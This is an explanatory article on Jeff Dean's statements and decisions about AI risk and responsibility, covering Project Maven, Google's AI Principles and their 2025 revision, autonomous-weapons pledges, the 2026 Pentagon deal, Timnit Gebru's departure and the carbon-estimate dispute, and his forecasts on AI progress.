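# Jeff Dean's public statements on AI risk and responsibility, 2018 to 2025

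## Dean's posts at Google, the AI Principles and his stand on autonomous weapons

Jeff Dean is an American computer scientist who worked at Google from 1999 until August 2026. He co-founded Google Brain, the company's deep learning group, and took charge of Google's AI research in April 2018, after Apple hired away his predecessor, John Giannandrea. In April 2023 Google merged Brain with DeepMind, the London laboratory it had bought in 2014, to form Google DeepMind, and made Dean Google's chief scientist. He also became a co-lead of Gemini, the merged laboratory's family of models. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google reveals big shakeup in its AI teams as Jeff Dean leaves* (2026), he left to start a company, Discovery Loop, with his colleague Sanjay Ghemawat.

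A few terms recur in Dean's statements about AI risk. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual tasks about as well as people, though definitions vary widely. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future. An AI system is misaligned if it pursues aims other than those its makers intended.

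Readers have to piece together Dean's views from interviews, letters, staff emails and posts on X, which deserve different amounts of trust. An edited interview quotes his words, but the journalist selects them and the outlet supplies the rest. A signed letter is more reliable because its wording is public and fixed, but somebody else usually wrote it, and a signature shows agreement with the letter as a whole, not with each argument. A leaked staff email, such as the one Dean sent about the researcher Timnit Gebru's departure in 2020, is good evidence of what he told his staff but weaker evidence of what happened, since a manager in a dispute has a case to make. His posts on X come straight from him, but they are short, and when he marks one as personal opinion, he isn't speaking for anyone else at Google.

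### Project Maven and the AI Principles

Dean took over Google's AI research in the middle of a staff revolt over a military contract. The US Department of Defense had begun Project Maven in 2017 because its drones recorded more video than its analysts could watch, and it wanted computer-vision software to pick out objects in the footage. In March 2018 it became public that Google was one of the suppliers. Google said the work was "for non-offensive purposes", as quoted in the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Google, other companies must endorse ban*. The models used unclassified data and open-source software available to any Google Cloud customer, and they flagged images for a person to review. The Campaign, a coalition that seeks a treaty against autonomous weapons, replied that software for identifying objects could easily be adapted to identify targets.

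Many Google engineers feared the same thing. AI Now Institute's *The Great Google Revolt* traces the protest to an internal blog post by an engineer, Liz Fong-Jones. Meredith Whittaker, who led Google's Open Research Group, thought that if the company could help drone warfare without backlash from its staff, it would have crossed a significant line. Some managers worried about press coverage. A VentureBeat (2018) newsletter quoted emails from the previous autumn in which Fei-Fei Li, chief scientist of Google Cloud, urged colleagues planning the announcement to "Avoid at ALL COSTS any mention or implication of AI". Google expected Maven to bring in hundreds of millions of dollars and reportedly saw it as tied to a cloud contract worth billions.

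In April about 4,000 employees petitioned Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, to end the company's part in Maven (Castelino, 2018, *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons*). About a dozen people resigned, and more than 1,000 academics signed their own petition. On 1 June a Google executive told staff that the company would not renew the contract. Six days later Pichai published the AI Principles.

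The AI Principles had two parts, the first of which set out seven aims for Google: build AI that benefits society, avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias, build and test for safety, keep its systems accountable to people, design for privacy, uphold high standards of scientific excellence, and offer the technology only for uses consistent with the other six aims. Google had already begun some of this work. In May 2018, Dean had told VentureBeat that the company was writing guidelines for assessing bias, and that he wanted a fairness review for machine learning in its products, modeled on its security and privacy reviews.

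In the second part Google listed four kinds of application that it would not pursue:

1. Technology that causes or is likely to cause overall harm. Where there was a material risk of harm, Google would go ahead only if it believed that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks.
2. Weapons, and anything else whose "principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people".
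3. Surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms.
4. Technology whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

Pichai added that Google would keep working with governments and militaries in other fields, such as cybersecurity, training, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

This was less than the protesters had asked for. They had written that Google should not be "in the business of war", and they wanted a policy that neither the company nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology". For someone who holds that view, it makes little difference that an analyst comes between the software and the missile, because Google has still made the killing easier. Castelino cites critics of the drone programme who had another reason for distrust. The United States disclosed little about its strikes, and there was evidence that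 they killed more civilians than it reported.

Dean had made the case for a narrower line a month before the Principles came out. He told VentureBeat that the company faced a continuum of decisions. Offering Gmail to the armed forces "seems fine to me", he said, but he thought most people had qualms about autonomous weapons. An army needs email, payroll and hospitals like any other large employer, and a company that refused to sell it anything would prevent very little harm. The dispute, however, was about work between these two extremes, and Dean did not say where Maven fell on the continuum.

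Google had always described Maven as non-offensive, so by its own account the weapons exclusion in the Principles would not obviously have ruled the project out. The protest, not the Principles, ended the contract, though Google still planned to work on Maven until the contract ran out in 2019. Still, the exclusions had some effect. Alex Turner, a research scientist who left Google DeepMind in 2026 and has no wish to flatter the company, credits them in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (2026) with leading Google to drop its bid for a $10 billion contract later in 2018.

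### Which letters Dean signed

Dean's position was older and narrower than Google's. In July 2015, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, he co-signed an open letter calling for a ban on autonomous weapons, along with two Google colleagues, the research director Peter Norvig and the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), defines such weapons as ones that select and engage targets without human intervention. This includes armed quadcopters that search for people who fit a set description, but not cruise missiles or remotely piloted drones for which humans make all the targeting decisions.

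The letter's argument is about proliferation. The signers granted that replacing soldiers with machines could spare lives on the side that owns the machines, but noted that it also makes war easier to start. They were more concerned that if one major power pressed ahead, the others would follow, starting an arms race. Because autonomous weapons need no rare materials, they expected them to become cheap, unlike nuclear weapons, and to reach terrorists and dictators sooner or later. They added that most AI researchers did not want to build weapons, and that a public backlash against those who did could deprive society of the benefits of AI. The signers asked for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control".

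None of this would have stopped Maven, because people reviewed what the software flagged. A researcher could sign the 2015 letter in good conscience and still think the drone contract acceptable. It therefore matters whether Dean also signed the 2018 staff letter, but the reporting conflicts. In its account of the May interview, VentureBeat wrote that he did not specify whether he had. A few weeks later, its newsletter counted "AI chief Jeff Dean" among more than 3,000 employees who had signed letters against Google's taking part in autonomous weaponry.

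The newsletter is probably wrong, or at least loosely worded. Dean had told VentureBeat about a letter on autonomous weapons, whereas the employees' letter was about Maven and warfare technology in general. The newsletter most likely conflates the two, and the evidence is too weak to list Dean among the signers of the Maven letter.

Dean told VentureBeat that he had signed the letter "about six or nine months ago", though he did not know exactly when. That would put his signing in the second half of 2017. An open letter to the United Nations appeared that August, but it came from founders of robotics and AI companies, and Dean was not one. He may have misremembered the date of the 2015 letter. Or he may have signed it late, since it stayed open for signatures, though the Campaign's dating counts against this.

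Dean signed a pledge against lethal autonomous weapons that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published in July 2018, a month after the AI Principles. The World Economic Forum's *These tech leaders have signed a pledge against killer robots* (2018) names him among the signers, and Turner found him on the list eight years later. Meyer (2018) reported in *Top AI Researchers—Including Elon Musk—Pledge to Never, Ever Help Anyone* that more than 2,400 people had signed by the time the pledge was launched at a conference in Stockholm. The founders of DeepMind signed, as did DeepMind itself.

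The pledge committed its signers to more than the 2015 letter, which had called on governments to act. By 2018, 26 states backed a ban, but five, including the United States, had rejected even negotiating new law. The pledge's signers therefore promised that, in the absence of a treaty, they themselves would "neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade, or use" of these weapons. The Future of Life Institute (2018) hoped that their example would encourage lawmakers to reach an international agreement. The meaning of "participate" is clear enough, but "support" is much broader and was bound to cause trouble eventually for a senior executive of a company that sells AI to governments.

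### The revision of February 2025

On 4 February 2025 Google rewrote the AI Principles and dropped the list of applications it would not pursue, including the exclusions for weapons and surveillance. It replaced the old text with three broad commitments, to bold innovation, responsible development and collaboration, and kept a reference to international law and human rights.

Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, co-wrote the announcement and became the main defender of the change. According to The Irish Times' *Google staff urge chief executive to block US military AI use* (2026), he argued that the world had changed since Google bought DeepMind in 2014, that several companies' frontier models were now widely available, and that American technology companies had a duty to help the country defend itself. The availability of other models is as good a reason for keeping the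 exclusion as for dropping it, because the armed forces lose little when Google abstains if they can buy a comparable model elsewhere. The argument from duty is more serious, but a duty to help with defence does not by itself require a company to give up every limit on how it helps.

Hassabis also said in an interview that nothing had changed about the principles, because the test had always been whether the benefits substantially outweighed the risk of harm. Turner objects that people commit to a principle in advance so that they won't argue themselves out of it later. The 2018 text supports Turner. The test of benefits against risks appeared in the first exclusion, on overall harm, but not in the exclusion on weapons, which Google had said it would not build whatever the benefits.

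Others protested too. Hinton, who had left Google in 2023, said he was very disappointed and speculated that the company feared the Trump administration would treat it badly, but admitted he had no inside information. Senator Markey's office (2025) published a letter to Pichai asking why Google had removed the limits and whether it was already developing anything that could count as a weapon.

Dean's view of the revision is harder to establish. The Irish Times covers both the change and Dean's opinions on military AI but quotes no comment from him on the new text. The closest thing to one is a post on X a year later, in which he said he still stood by the 2018 commitment against lethal autonomous weapons. His own position therefore had not changed with Google's, but the post does not show whether he argued against the revision inside the company.

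### The staff letter of 2026

By then the Pentagon wanted AI companies to accept "all lawful use" of their models, a demand that the arguments of 2018 had hardly considered. Gemini is a general-purpose model that can draft a memo, summarise intercepted messages or help to choose a target. It therefore has no "principal purpose" in the sense of the old exclusion, and it can sit anywhere on Dean's continuum depending on who is using it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, held out for two exceptions, domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The administration then cancelled Anthropic's government contracts and labelled it a supply-chain risk. Nolan (2026) notes in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* that only foreign companies had previously received that label.

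According to The Irish Times, Dean used X in February 2026 to argue that mass surveillance violates the US Fourth Amendment's protection against unreasonable searches and discourages people from speaking freely, and to reaffirm his stand on autonomous weapons. He had already voiced support for Anthropic's position when his staff wrote to him, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines on Pentagon surveillance*.

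The New York Times reported the staff letter in late February and put the number of signers at more than 100. Turner, who organised it, says it gathered about 250 within a day or two. The signers asked Dean to "do everything in your power" to stop any deal that would allow Gemini to be used for surveillance of American citizens or in autonomous weapons without human oversight. They asked for much less than the Maven protesters had, since their letter would have allowed most military uses of Gemini. It also asked for less than many of the signers wanted. In a footnote, they explained that they opposed warrantless surveillance of anyone in the world but had left this out of their request to improve their chances. Turner now regrets the omission, arguing that people should not give up a demand before negotiations start.

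Two other letters from the same months are easy to confuse with this one. In the first, Google and OpenAI staff jointly urged their leaders to keep to Anthropic's two limits. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) counted just over 200 signatures on 26 February, and by 10 March there were nearly 900. In the second, in late April, more than 560 Google employees asked Pichai to refuse all classified work. They argued, according to The Next Web's *Google's AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*, that Google cannot see what its models do on networks cut off from the outside, so trust would be the only safeguard.

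Turner reports no public reply from Dean to the letter addressed to him. On 9 March, hours after Anthropic sued over the supply-chain label, more than 30 employees of Google and OpenAI filed an amicus brief, a document in which outsiders advise a court. Dean was the most senior Google employee to sign it. The signers argued that punishing a leading American AI company would make the country less competitive in AI. They signed in a personal capacity, and Google itself filed nothing, although Microsoft did. The New York Times reported later that month that the Google signatures had added to some officials' worries that the company might back out of military work again, as it had in 2018.

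It did not stop the deal, and at the end of April Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI for "any lawful government purpose". The contract includes a statement that the system is not intended, and should not be used, for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But it gives Google no right to veto lawful government decisions, and it requires the company to help adjust its safety filters at the government's request. Turner called the deal "shameful" on X (Fortune, 2026).

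Turner argues that Dean had in effect already promised to resign. Dean had pledged not to support the development or use of autonomous weapons, and Turner thinks he cannot keep that pledge while building the best model he can for a company that has given up control over whether its model goes into them. Turner met Dean for lunch on 17 March and brought a 25-page proposal for binding contract terms and a review body that Dean would have headed. Dean did not take up the idea, and Turner keeps the rest of the conversation private. Turner infers from the weak final contract that Dean never threatened to leave, and believes such a threat could have stopped the deal.

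That inference is shaky. The Pentagon was demanding the same "all lawful use" terms from every supplier, and the contract would have been the same if Pichai had ignored a threat. Turner is also a party to the dispute, though a fair-minded one. He writes that Dean was the only Google executive who acted publicly, and that he respects him for it. Dean has a partial defense on the pledge itself. Selling a general-purpose model under a contract that disclaims autonomous weapons is different from building them, and Google still turns down some weapons work. In February 2026, after an internal ethics review, it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms, though it officially cited a lack of resources.

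Turner's more modest point is harder to answer. Turner thinks a signer in Dean's position could honestly explain in public why staying was consistent with the pledge, say he no longer held to it, or quit. When Turner published the essay on 15 July 2026, Dean had done none of these. Dean left three weeks later, but Pichai described the parting as friendly and Google is investing in the new company, so there is little reason to read it as a resignation over the Pentagon deal.

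## Timnit Gebru's departure and the dispute over research review

Dean's other long dispute with Google's staff was about research, and this time many of them were protesting his own decision. It began with a paper on large language models, AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text to predict and produce language. Timnit Gebru, one of its two lead authors, ran Google's Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. She was known for helping to show that commercial face-analysis software worked almost perfectly on white men and badly on Black women. According to Simonite (2021), in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*, Dean and Samy Bengio, later her manager, encouraged her to consider joining Google Brain at a workshop in December 2017.

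### The paper and the order to withdraw it

In September 2020 about 40 Google employees met to discuss the future of language models, but nobody had invited Gebru's team. That month she contacted Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and the two began a survey of the technology's risks. Mitchell, three more of Gebru's colleagues and one of Bender's students joined them.

The draft, which Bender gave to MIT Technology Review for *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020), contained no experiments and drew four risks from earlier research. The first was the financial cost and carbon emissions of training, which favor rich organizations while climate change hits poor communities hardest. The second was that nobody can check such a large amount of training text, so models absorb racist and sexist language from the web and reflect the countries where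 most of it is written. The third was that building ever larger models was drawing effort away from systems that might understand language, or learn from smaller and better-chosen data. The fourth was that fluent text fools people, sometimes by accident. In 2017, Facebook's software translated a Palestinian man's "good morning" as "attack them", which led to his arrest.

The published version of *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru et al., 2021) advised developers to collect only as much text as they could document. This advice was awkward for Google, which was already using its own language model, BERT, to help interpret search queries.

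In Gebru's annual review that October, Dean urged her to work with other teams on making language software consistent with the AI Principles. She told him about the draft paper, and he replied, "Definitely not my area of expertise, but would definitely learn from reading it". On 7 October she submitted the paper for publication review, Google's internal approval process for research before it leaves the company. According to Vice, she received approval a day later.

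About six weeks after that, Megan Kacholia, the vice president above Bengio, called Gebru to a video meeting at short notice. Kacholia told her to withdraw the paper or take the Google authors' names off it by 27 November, the day after Thanksgiving. Kacholia also gave Bengio a document listing the paper's faults but told him to read it to Gebru, not send it. By Gebru's account, the unnamed critics proposed no specific edits. They complained that the authors treated their topics "casually" and were too bleak, and said Google had engineered its own uses of language models to avoid the problems the paper raised. Gebru sent back six pages asking how she might revise the paper. Kacholia replied by asking her to confirm that she would comply.

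On Tuesday 1 December Gebru wrote two emails. In one she told Kacholia that she would take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent process for the future. Otherwise she would leave, after taking time to make sure her team could cope.

The other email went to an internal mailing list for women in Google Brain and their allies. Platformer printed it in full in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. Gebru accused the company of "silencing marginalized voices" and told colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity, saying no one held the leadership accountable for the results. She suggested looking for ways to put pressure on Google from outside. The following night, Kacholia rejected the deal and ended Gebru's employment immediately.

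### Dean's case and the emails

On Thursday Dean sent the research staff his account, which he later put online. He wrote that Gebru and her co-authors had shared the paper one day before its deadline, although "we require two weeks for this sort of review", and that it had gone to the conference before the reviewers could respond. A team from several parts of the company then found that it "didn't meet our bar for publication". He said the paper discussed the environmental impact of large models but disregarded later research showing much greater efficiency, and raised concerns about bias without taking account of recent work on reducing it. He and Kacholia had made the final decision. According to Dean, Gebru then set conditions for staying, including the names of everyone they had consulted, and said she would otherwise arrange a date to leave. Dean wrote, "We accept and respect her decision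 to resign from Google".

Gebru replied that Google had fired her, and she blamed censorship, racism and sexism. Her supporters argued that the company had used its review process to suppress criticism of a technology it was making money from. By the following Monday, 2,040 Google employees and 2,658 outsiders had signed a protest letter. Many were already inclined to distrust Google. Fortune (2020) noted that on the day Gebru left, the US labor board accused the company of illegally dismissing workers who had organized earlier protests.

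Gebru's departure was not clearly a resignation. DatacenterDynamics pointed out that the email containing her conditions was not public, but Dean's summary and her own agree that she would leave at some later date if Google refused them. Google refused and chose an earlier date. Kacholia wrote that "The end of your employment should happen faster than your email reflects", citing Gebru's message to the mailing list. Rappler quotes a line Gebru posted from Kacholia's email, in which Google described her behavior as "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager". That is a reason for firing someone, and Dean left it out of his explanation. He mentioned the message to the list only to say that he felt bad about it and that people should carry on with their diversity work.

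Removing a manager because she has told staff to look for outside pressure is a dismissal, even if an employer may reasonably not want her to serve out a notice period. Bengio, Gebru's manager, knew of no resignation. Vice adds that under California law, a worker who gives notice with a date and is then removed immediately counts as fired. That rule may not fit exactly, since Gebru had offered to agree on a date but had not named one. In ordinary language, however, Google fired her after she threatened to resign and before she had done so.

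### Was the review normal?

Dean was probably right about the dates, but the two-week rule seems to have had little effect in practice. Google staff collected figures on earlier approvals and published them in the protest letter. According to Vice, the figures showed that most approvals came just before the deadline and 41 percent came after it. They come from one side of the dispute and don't separate routine papers from sensitive ones, for which Google may have been stricter. Still, they make it hard to treat a day's notice as serious misconduct. Dean also weakened his case by writing that the paper "was approved for submission". Somebody at Google had therefore let it through, and if that was a mistake, the company was as responsible for it as Gebru.

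Gebru said she had sent the draft to more than 30 researchers and had told the public relations and policy staff about it before writing began. In two months, she wrote, those staff had only asked for updates.

The complaint about missing research is an even weaker reason for withdrawing the paper. The draft had 128 references. MIT Technology Review found that it cited some work on making models smaller and on measuring their bias, but that the authors considered these efforts insufficient. The published version covers several methods of shrinking models and several tools for measuring energy use, though the authors may have added some of these after the dispute. Dean may well have been right that important papers were missing, but authors deal with that by adding them, and Bender said she was "very open" to suggestions. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, wrote that reviewers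 had always checked his submissions for sensitive material, "never for the quality of the literature review".

Dean said Google wanted its research review to rival that of peer-reviewed journals. Journals keep their reviewers anonymous, so Gebru was asking for more than a journal would have given her when she demanded the reviewers' names. But journals send authors the criticism in writing and usually let them answer it. Gebru had the criticism of her paper read aloud to her, and when she responded, she got no reply on the substance. The conference's reviewers later accepted the paper.

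The charge that Google suppressed the paper has some support. The objections that Bengio read out were partly about tone and about Google's own products, and Dean mentioned neither in his email. One employee told Simonite that resistance to a paper grew "the closer the research started getting to search and ads". But Kacholia's alternative would have allowed Bender and her student to publish the same criticisms without Google's name. Refusing to put its name to the paper was bad enough for a company that advertises open research, but it was less serious than keeping the findings from the public. Simonite could not establish who first objected or why, and some insiders suspected a turf war with other teams working on responsible AI. The evidence supports the narrower charge that Google treated this paper more harshly than others, most likely because it was commercially sensitive.

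Google's handling of other papers makes that reading more plausible. Dave and Dastin found an internal webpage listing "sensitive topics" for extra review, including any study of bias in Google's own services. Nicholas Carlini, a Google researcher, complained in an internal email that company lawyers had altered another paper on language models after Gebru left. He wrote that they had played down the problems it reported and removed references to Google's technology, and compared this to "Big Brother stepping in".

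### The carbon estimates

Dean repeated his complaint about the environmental section of "Stochastic Parrots" so often that colleagues joked about carving "I have an objection to Parrots section three" on his tombstone. Readers can check the complaint against the numbers in a paper he later co-wrote.

In that section, Bender and colleagues relied on a 2019 estimate by Emma Strubell, then a graduate student at the University of Massachusetts, and two co-authors. It covered a neural architecture search run by Google, which produced a design called the Evolved Transformer. In such a search, a computer tries out many model designs and keeps the best. Strubell's group put the search's emissions at 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, roughly what five American cars emit over their lifetimes.

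*Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021), on which Dean was the last author, used Google's records. The search had run on 200 chips for 6.8 days. Each chip, with its share of the supporting equipment, drew 208 watts on average, and the data center used another 10 percent for cooling and other overhead, for a total of about 7,500 kilowatt-hours. At 0.431 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, the search emitted 3.2 tonnes, about 1/88 of the estimate.

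Most of the gap came from a misunderstanding. Google's researchers had tested the candidate designs on a small stand-in task and scaled up only the winners, whereas Strubell's group assumed every design was trained at full size. That made their estimate 18.7 times too high even for an average organization. The remaining factor of about 4.7 came from Google's efficiency, because Strubell's group had assumed ordinary graphics chips and an average American data center, where overhead adds 58 percent to energy use. The power Google used for the search was about as carbon-intensive as the national average, so cleaner electricity didn't contribute to the gap.

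Strubell accepts that Dean's figure is "technically more correct" but objects that he had proprietary information, such as the carbon intensity of Google's data centers. Carbon intensity doesn't explain this gap, but the broader objection is fair. Patterson and colleagues themselves wrote that the small stand-in task was easy to miss in the published research, and they credited Strubell's group with considerable effort.

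The correction does expose an error in the Stochastic Parrots paper. Bender and colleagues wrote that Strubell's group had "trained" a model with architecture search and estimated the emissions of that training. The group had actually estimated the emissions of a search run by others. Such a search is very different from training a model, because developers run it once and can reuse the result many times. According to Patterson and colleagues, using the Evolved Transformer in a single later model, the chatbot Meena, saved 48.5 tonnes of emissions, about 15 times what the search had produced.

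But the correction came out in April 2021, a month after the conference and half a year after Gebru submitted her draft, so she could not have cited it. If people at Google already knew that the figure was wrong, the obvious thing was to tell her and ask her to change a paragraph.

The smaller number also does not resolve her concern, which was about large language models in general. Patterson and colleagues calculated that training OpenAI's GPT-3 had emitted 552 tonnes, nearly twice the disputed 284. Strubell had suggested adding such models to their paper. Training Google's own large models emitted much less, between 4 and 96 tonnes each, and training four of them took less than 0.005 percent of the electricity the company used in 2019. These figures cover only the final training runs, not the earlier trial runs or the energy later used to answer users' queries, which is usually greater.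 Strubell cites a later finding by Dean and his colleagues that machine learning as a whole used 10 to 15 percent of Google's energy between 2019 and 2021.

The two sides made much the same recommendations. Patterson and colleagues, like Bender and colleagues, wanted researchers to publish their energy use and conferences to reward efficiency. Patterson's group also granted that Bender and Gebru had raised "several legitimate issues". Dean's side was more optimistic, however. In *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (2022), Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, again including Dean, wrote that good practice could cut the emissions from training by a factor of up to 1,000, and that total emissions from training would fall if the whole field adopted it. That is a big condition, and the title omits it. Strubell calls the title's claim unsupported.

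Strubell also objects to Dean's conduct, writing that he kept returning to an old estimate on Twitter when newer and larger models mattered more, and that he ignored the difference in power between a famous executive and a junior researcher. Strubell worked part-time at Google from 2020 and says that dealings with Dean and David Patterson contributed to Strubell's decision to leave, but has not made the details public. A scientist is entitled to correct an error by a factor of 88 repeatedly. But Dean had also used the environmental section to justify rejecting a colleague's paper, so he had a stake in the argument that an ordinary critic would not.

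### Dismissals, apologies and new rules

In mid-December the remaining members of the Ethical AI team wrote to Pichai. They asked for an apology, Gebru's reinstatement and Kacholia's removal from their chain of command, writing, "We have lost trust in her as a leader", according to Fortune. VentureBeat (2020) reported that some leading researchers outside the company had begun refusing to review Google's AI papers.

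Google fired Mitchell next, on 19 February 2021, citing several violations of its conduct and security rules, including the removal of confidential documents. She had written a script to search her work email for notes on incidents she considered discriminatory, and Google had locked her out of its network in January. *Google takes action against another outspoken A.I. ethics researcher* (Kahn, 2021) treated the lockout as a possible prelude to firing her.

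On the same day, Google announced that it had ended its investigation into Gebru's departure. Dean wrote to staff that the company should have handled her exit "with more sensitivity", NDTV reported, and added, "And for that, I am sorry." He acknowledged that the episode had led some women and Black employees to question whether they belonged at Google. He did not apologize to Gebru directly or say that the decision about the paper had been wrong.

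The company tied executives' appraisals partly to diversity goals and doubled the human resources staff working on employee retention. It also put Marian Croak, a senior Black engineer, in charge of a single organization for responsible AI. Months earlier, Croak had told Gebru that the paper sounded interesting and had asked to see it.

Dean promised a clearer process for approving papers, admitting that the existing one had too many overlapping parts and that staff could not always tell what counted as sensitive. According to Fudzilla, managers tested a questionnaire to sort projects by risk and told staff that most papers would need no extra vetting. This addressed Gebru's complaint that nobody could say what the rules were, but not her larger one. A Google source told Simonite that work on sensitive or commercial topics would now need more input from lawyers and product teams, who had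 the most reason to soften it.

Bengio left for Apple after 14 years at Google. In May, Dean told CNET that Google had taken a "reputational hit" among people interested in AI ethics.

A similar dispute followed within a year. In March 2022 Google fired Satrajit Chatterjee, a researcher who had led a critique of a *Nature* paper on automated chip design that Dean had co-written. The New York Times reported that Google had refused to let Chatterjee's team publish the critique. Google said the critique fell short of its standards and that it had fired Chatterjee for cause. Regardless of the critique's merits, a company that rules on challenges to its own executive's research has a conflict of interest that better guidelines won't remove.

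In 2020 Dean defended publication review on grounds of scientific quality, but by 2023 Google was restricting what research it published for openly commercial reasons. OpenAI had built ChatGPT on the transformer, a design that Google's researchers had invented and published in 2017. According to The Washington Post, Dean told staff in February 2023 that Google would now share papers only after turning the work into products. In 2025 he described a less strict policy to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, saying that Google still published a great deal but held some work back for competitive reasons.

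## AGI and the pace of AI progress

Since at least 2018, Dean has talked about building general AI, but he avoids saying when it will arrive. His forecasts are about narrower things, such as the length of tasks a model can finish and how quickly researchers can test ideas, and some are specific enough to check.

### One model for many tasks

In *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), a book of interviews with AI researchers, Martin Ford asked Dean whether only DeepMind was working on AGI while the rest of Google stuck to practical uses. Dean agreed that DeepMind was more focused on AGI. He said DeepMind had a structured plan to solve a series of problems that might together lead to AGI. He said his own researchers' path was "a bit more organic". They picked something important that nobody could do yet, solved it, and then looked for the next problem.

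In 2018 developers usually trained a separate model for each task. Dean wanted a single model that could do hundreds of thousands of things and draw on all of them to learn a new one from far fewer examples, much as someone who has opened one kind of jar can work out how to open another. He expected this to take an enormous amount of computation, which was partly why Google was designing its own chips.

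Daphne Koller, a machine learning researcher interviewed in the same book, expected human-level AI to take longer. She thought it would need at least one more big leap, and probably several. She also doubted that computers could yet design neural networks as well as people, but Dean was already describing AutoML, a Google product that repeatedly ran machine learning experiments the way a human expert would.

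Dean's bet on a single model has held up well. He told the podcast Latent Space in February 2026 that Gemini grew out of a one-page memo in which he called Google "stupid" for spreading its computers and best people across several rival models. He proposed one model that would be good at everything. He would also like models built from parts of very different sizes, which separate teams could improve on their own, but this had not been realized by then. He conceded in 2025 that the usual methods worked so well that it was hard to switch.

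### Why Dean gives no date

Ford asked his interviewees to guess when AGI would arrive, but most would answer only anonymously, so the book gives no date for Dean. In The Moonshot Podcast's *Deep Dive* (2025), Dean said he avoids the subject because people define AGI so differently that the difficulty of achieving it varies by factors of a trillion.

He made narrower claims. Storyboard18 reported from the same interview that he thought current models were already better than the average person at most tasks that don't involve physical work, but he said they would fail at many things and fell short of human experts in some. Asked when AI would make discoveries faster than people, he said it was "probably already close to that in some domains".

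By the loosest definitions, AGI had arguably arrived by August 2025, while a system that beats the world's best expert at every task was still a long way off. A single date for AGI would therefore be meaningless without a definition. Still, Dean could have picked two or three definitions and given a date for each. He didn't, so nobody can check his foresight about AGI itself.

His comparison with the average person also sets a low bar. He meant someone trying a task for the first time, and he pointed out that most people are not very good at unfamiliar tasks. Employers hire people who have trained for the job, and a model can know more tax law than the average person without being able to do an accountant's work.

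### From ten steps to a thousand

Dean was more precise about reliability in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer*, published in February 2025 but apparently recorded the previous December. Shazeer, a fellow co-lead of Gemini, helped invent the transformer. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, asked whether AI capabilities might explode as models approached human intelligence. Shazeer said "Quite possibly", and Dean replied with an example.

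Dean said that models at the time could break a problem into five or ten steps but were not very reliable. He wanted them to go from completing ten-step tasks perfectly 80 percent of the time to completing tasks of 100 to 1,000 steps perfectly 90 percent of the time. Later in the conversation, he said he expected models to reach that level in two or three generations.

This is a bigger jump than it sounds. Suppose that each step succeeds with probability *p*, that steps fail independently, and that the model never repairs a mistake. It then completes a task of *n* steps with probability *p* to the power *n*. For ten steps at 80 percent, *p* is the tenth root of 0.8, or about 0.978, so the model gets about 2.2 percent of steps wrong. The same calculation gives the error rates that Dean's target would require:

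| Task | Success rate | Errors per step | Improvement needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 80% | 2.2% | starting point |
| 100 steps | 90% | 0.11% | about 21-fold |
| 1,000 steps | 90% | 0.011% | about 210-fold |

With no improvement, the model would finish a 100-step task about 11 percent of the time and a 1,000-step task about once in five billion attempts. Real models are less brittle than this because they can detect a failed test and try again. A model that catches most of its own mistakes can make many more of them and still finish the task. But if it misinterprets the task at the first step, every later step may be wasted.

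METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures something similar. Its "time horizon" is the length of task, in working time for a skilled person, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025, and found that it was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Under the assumptions above, a horizon 27 times as long means 27 times fewer errors per hour of work. That would put models just past the lower end of Dean's target within two years of the interview, but the comparison is rough because METR had moved to new and harder tasks in the meantime.

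However, Dean asked for 90 percent reliability, while the horizon is measured at 50 percent, and models' horizons are much shorter at higher reliability. In February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 14.5 hours. If errors came at a constant rate, the model should have completed 4.7-hour tasks 80 percent of the time, but the measured figure for that success rate was about one hour. Some tasks are evidently much harder for models than others of the same length.

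Dean also told Patel that he did not expect progress to slow over the next few generations. He was right, at least on tasks whose answers are easy to check. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, found that progress had clearly sped up on several measures since the first reasoning models came out in 2024, but cautioned that it may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are harder to verify.

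### The feedback loop

Much of the conversation with Patel was about a feedback loop in which AI improves the research, code or chips that produce the next, stronger AI. Dean thought better algorithms and training data contributed at least as much as extra hardware to each new Gemini generation, so faster research would matter a great deal.

Dean described the existing research process as a funnel in which researchers try many ideas on small models, test the survivors on medium-sized ones, and combine the best in a large training run. He suggested vetting 100,000 ideas at a thousandth of full scale. Dean said researchers might do all this 100 times faster if they could steer an automated search instead of "hand-babysitting lots of experiments themselves". He also told Md Nur, in *Double-clicking on AI’s progress with Google’s chief scientist Jeff Dean* (2025), that running an experiment on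 2,000 chips instead of 20 might give an answer 80 times faster.

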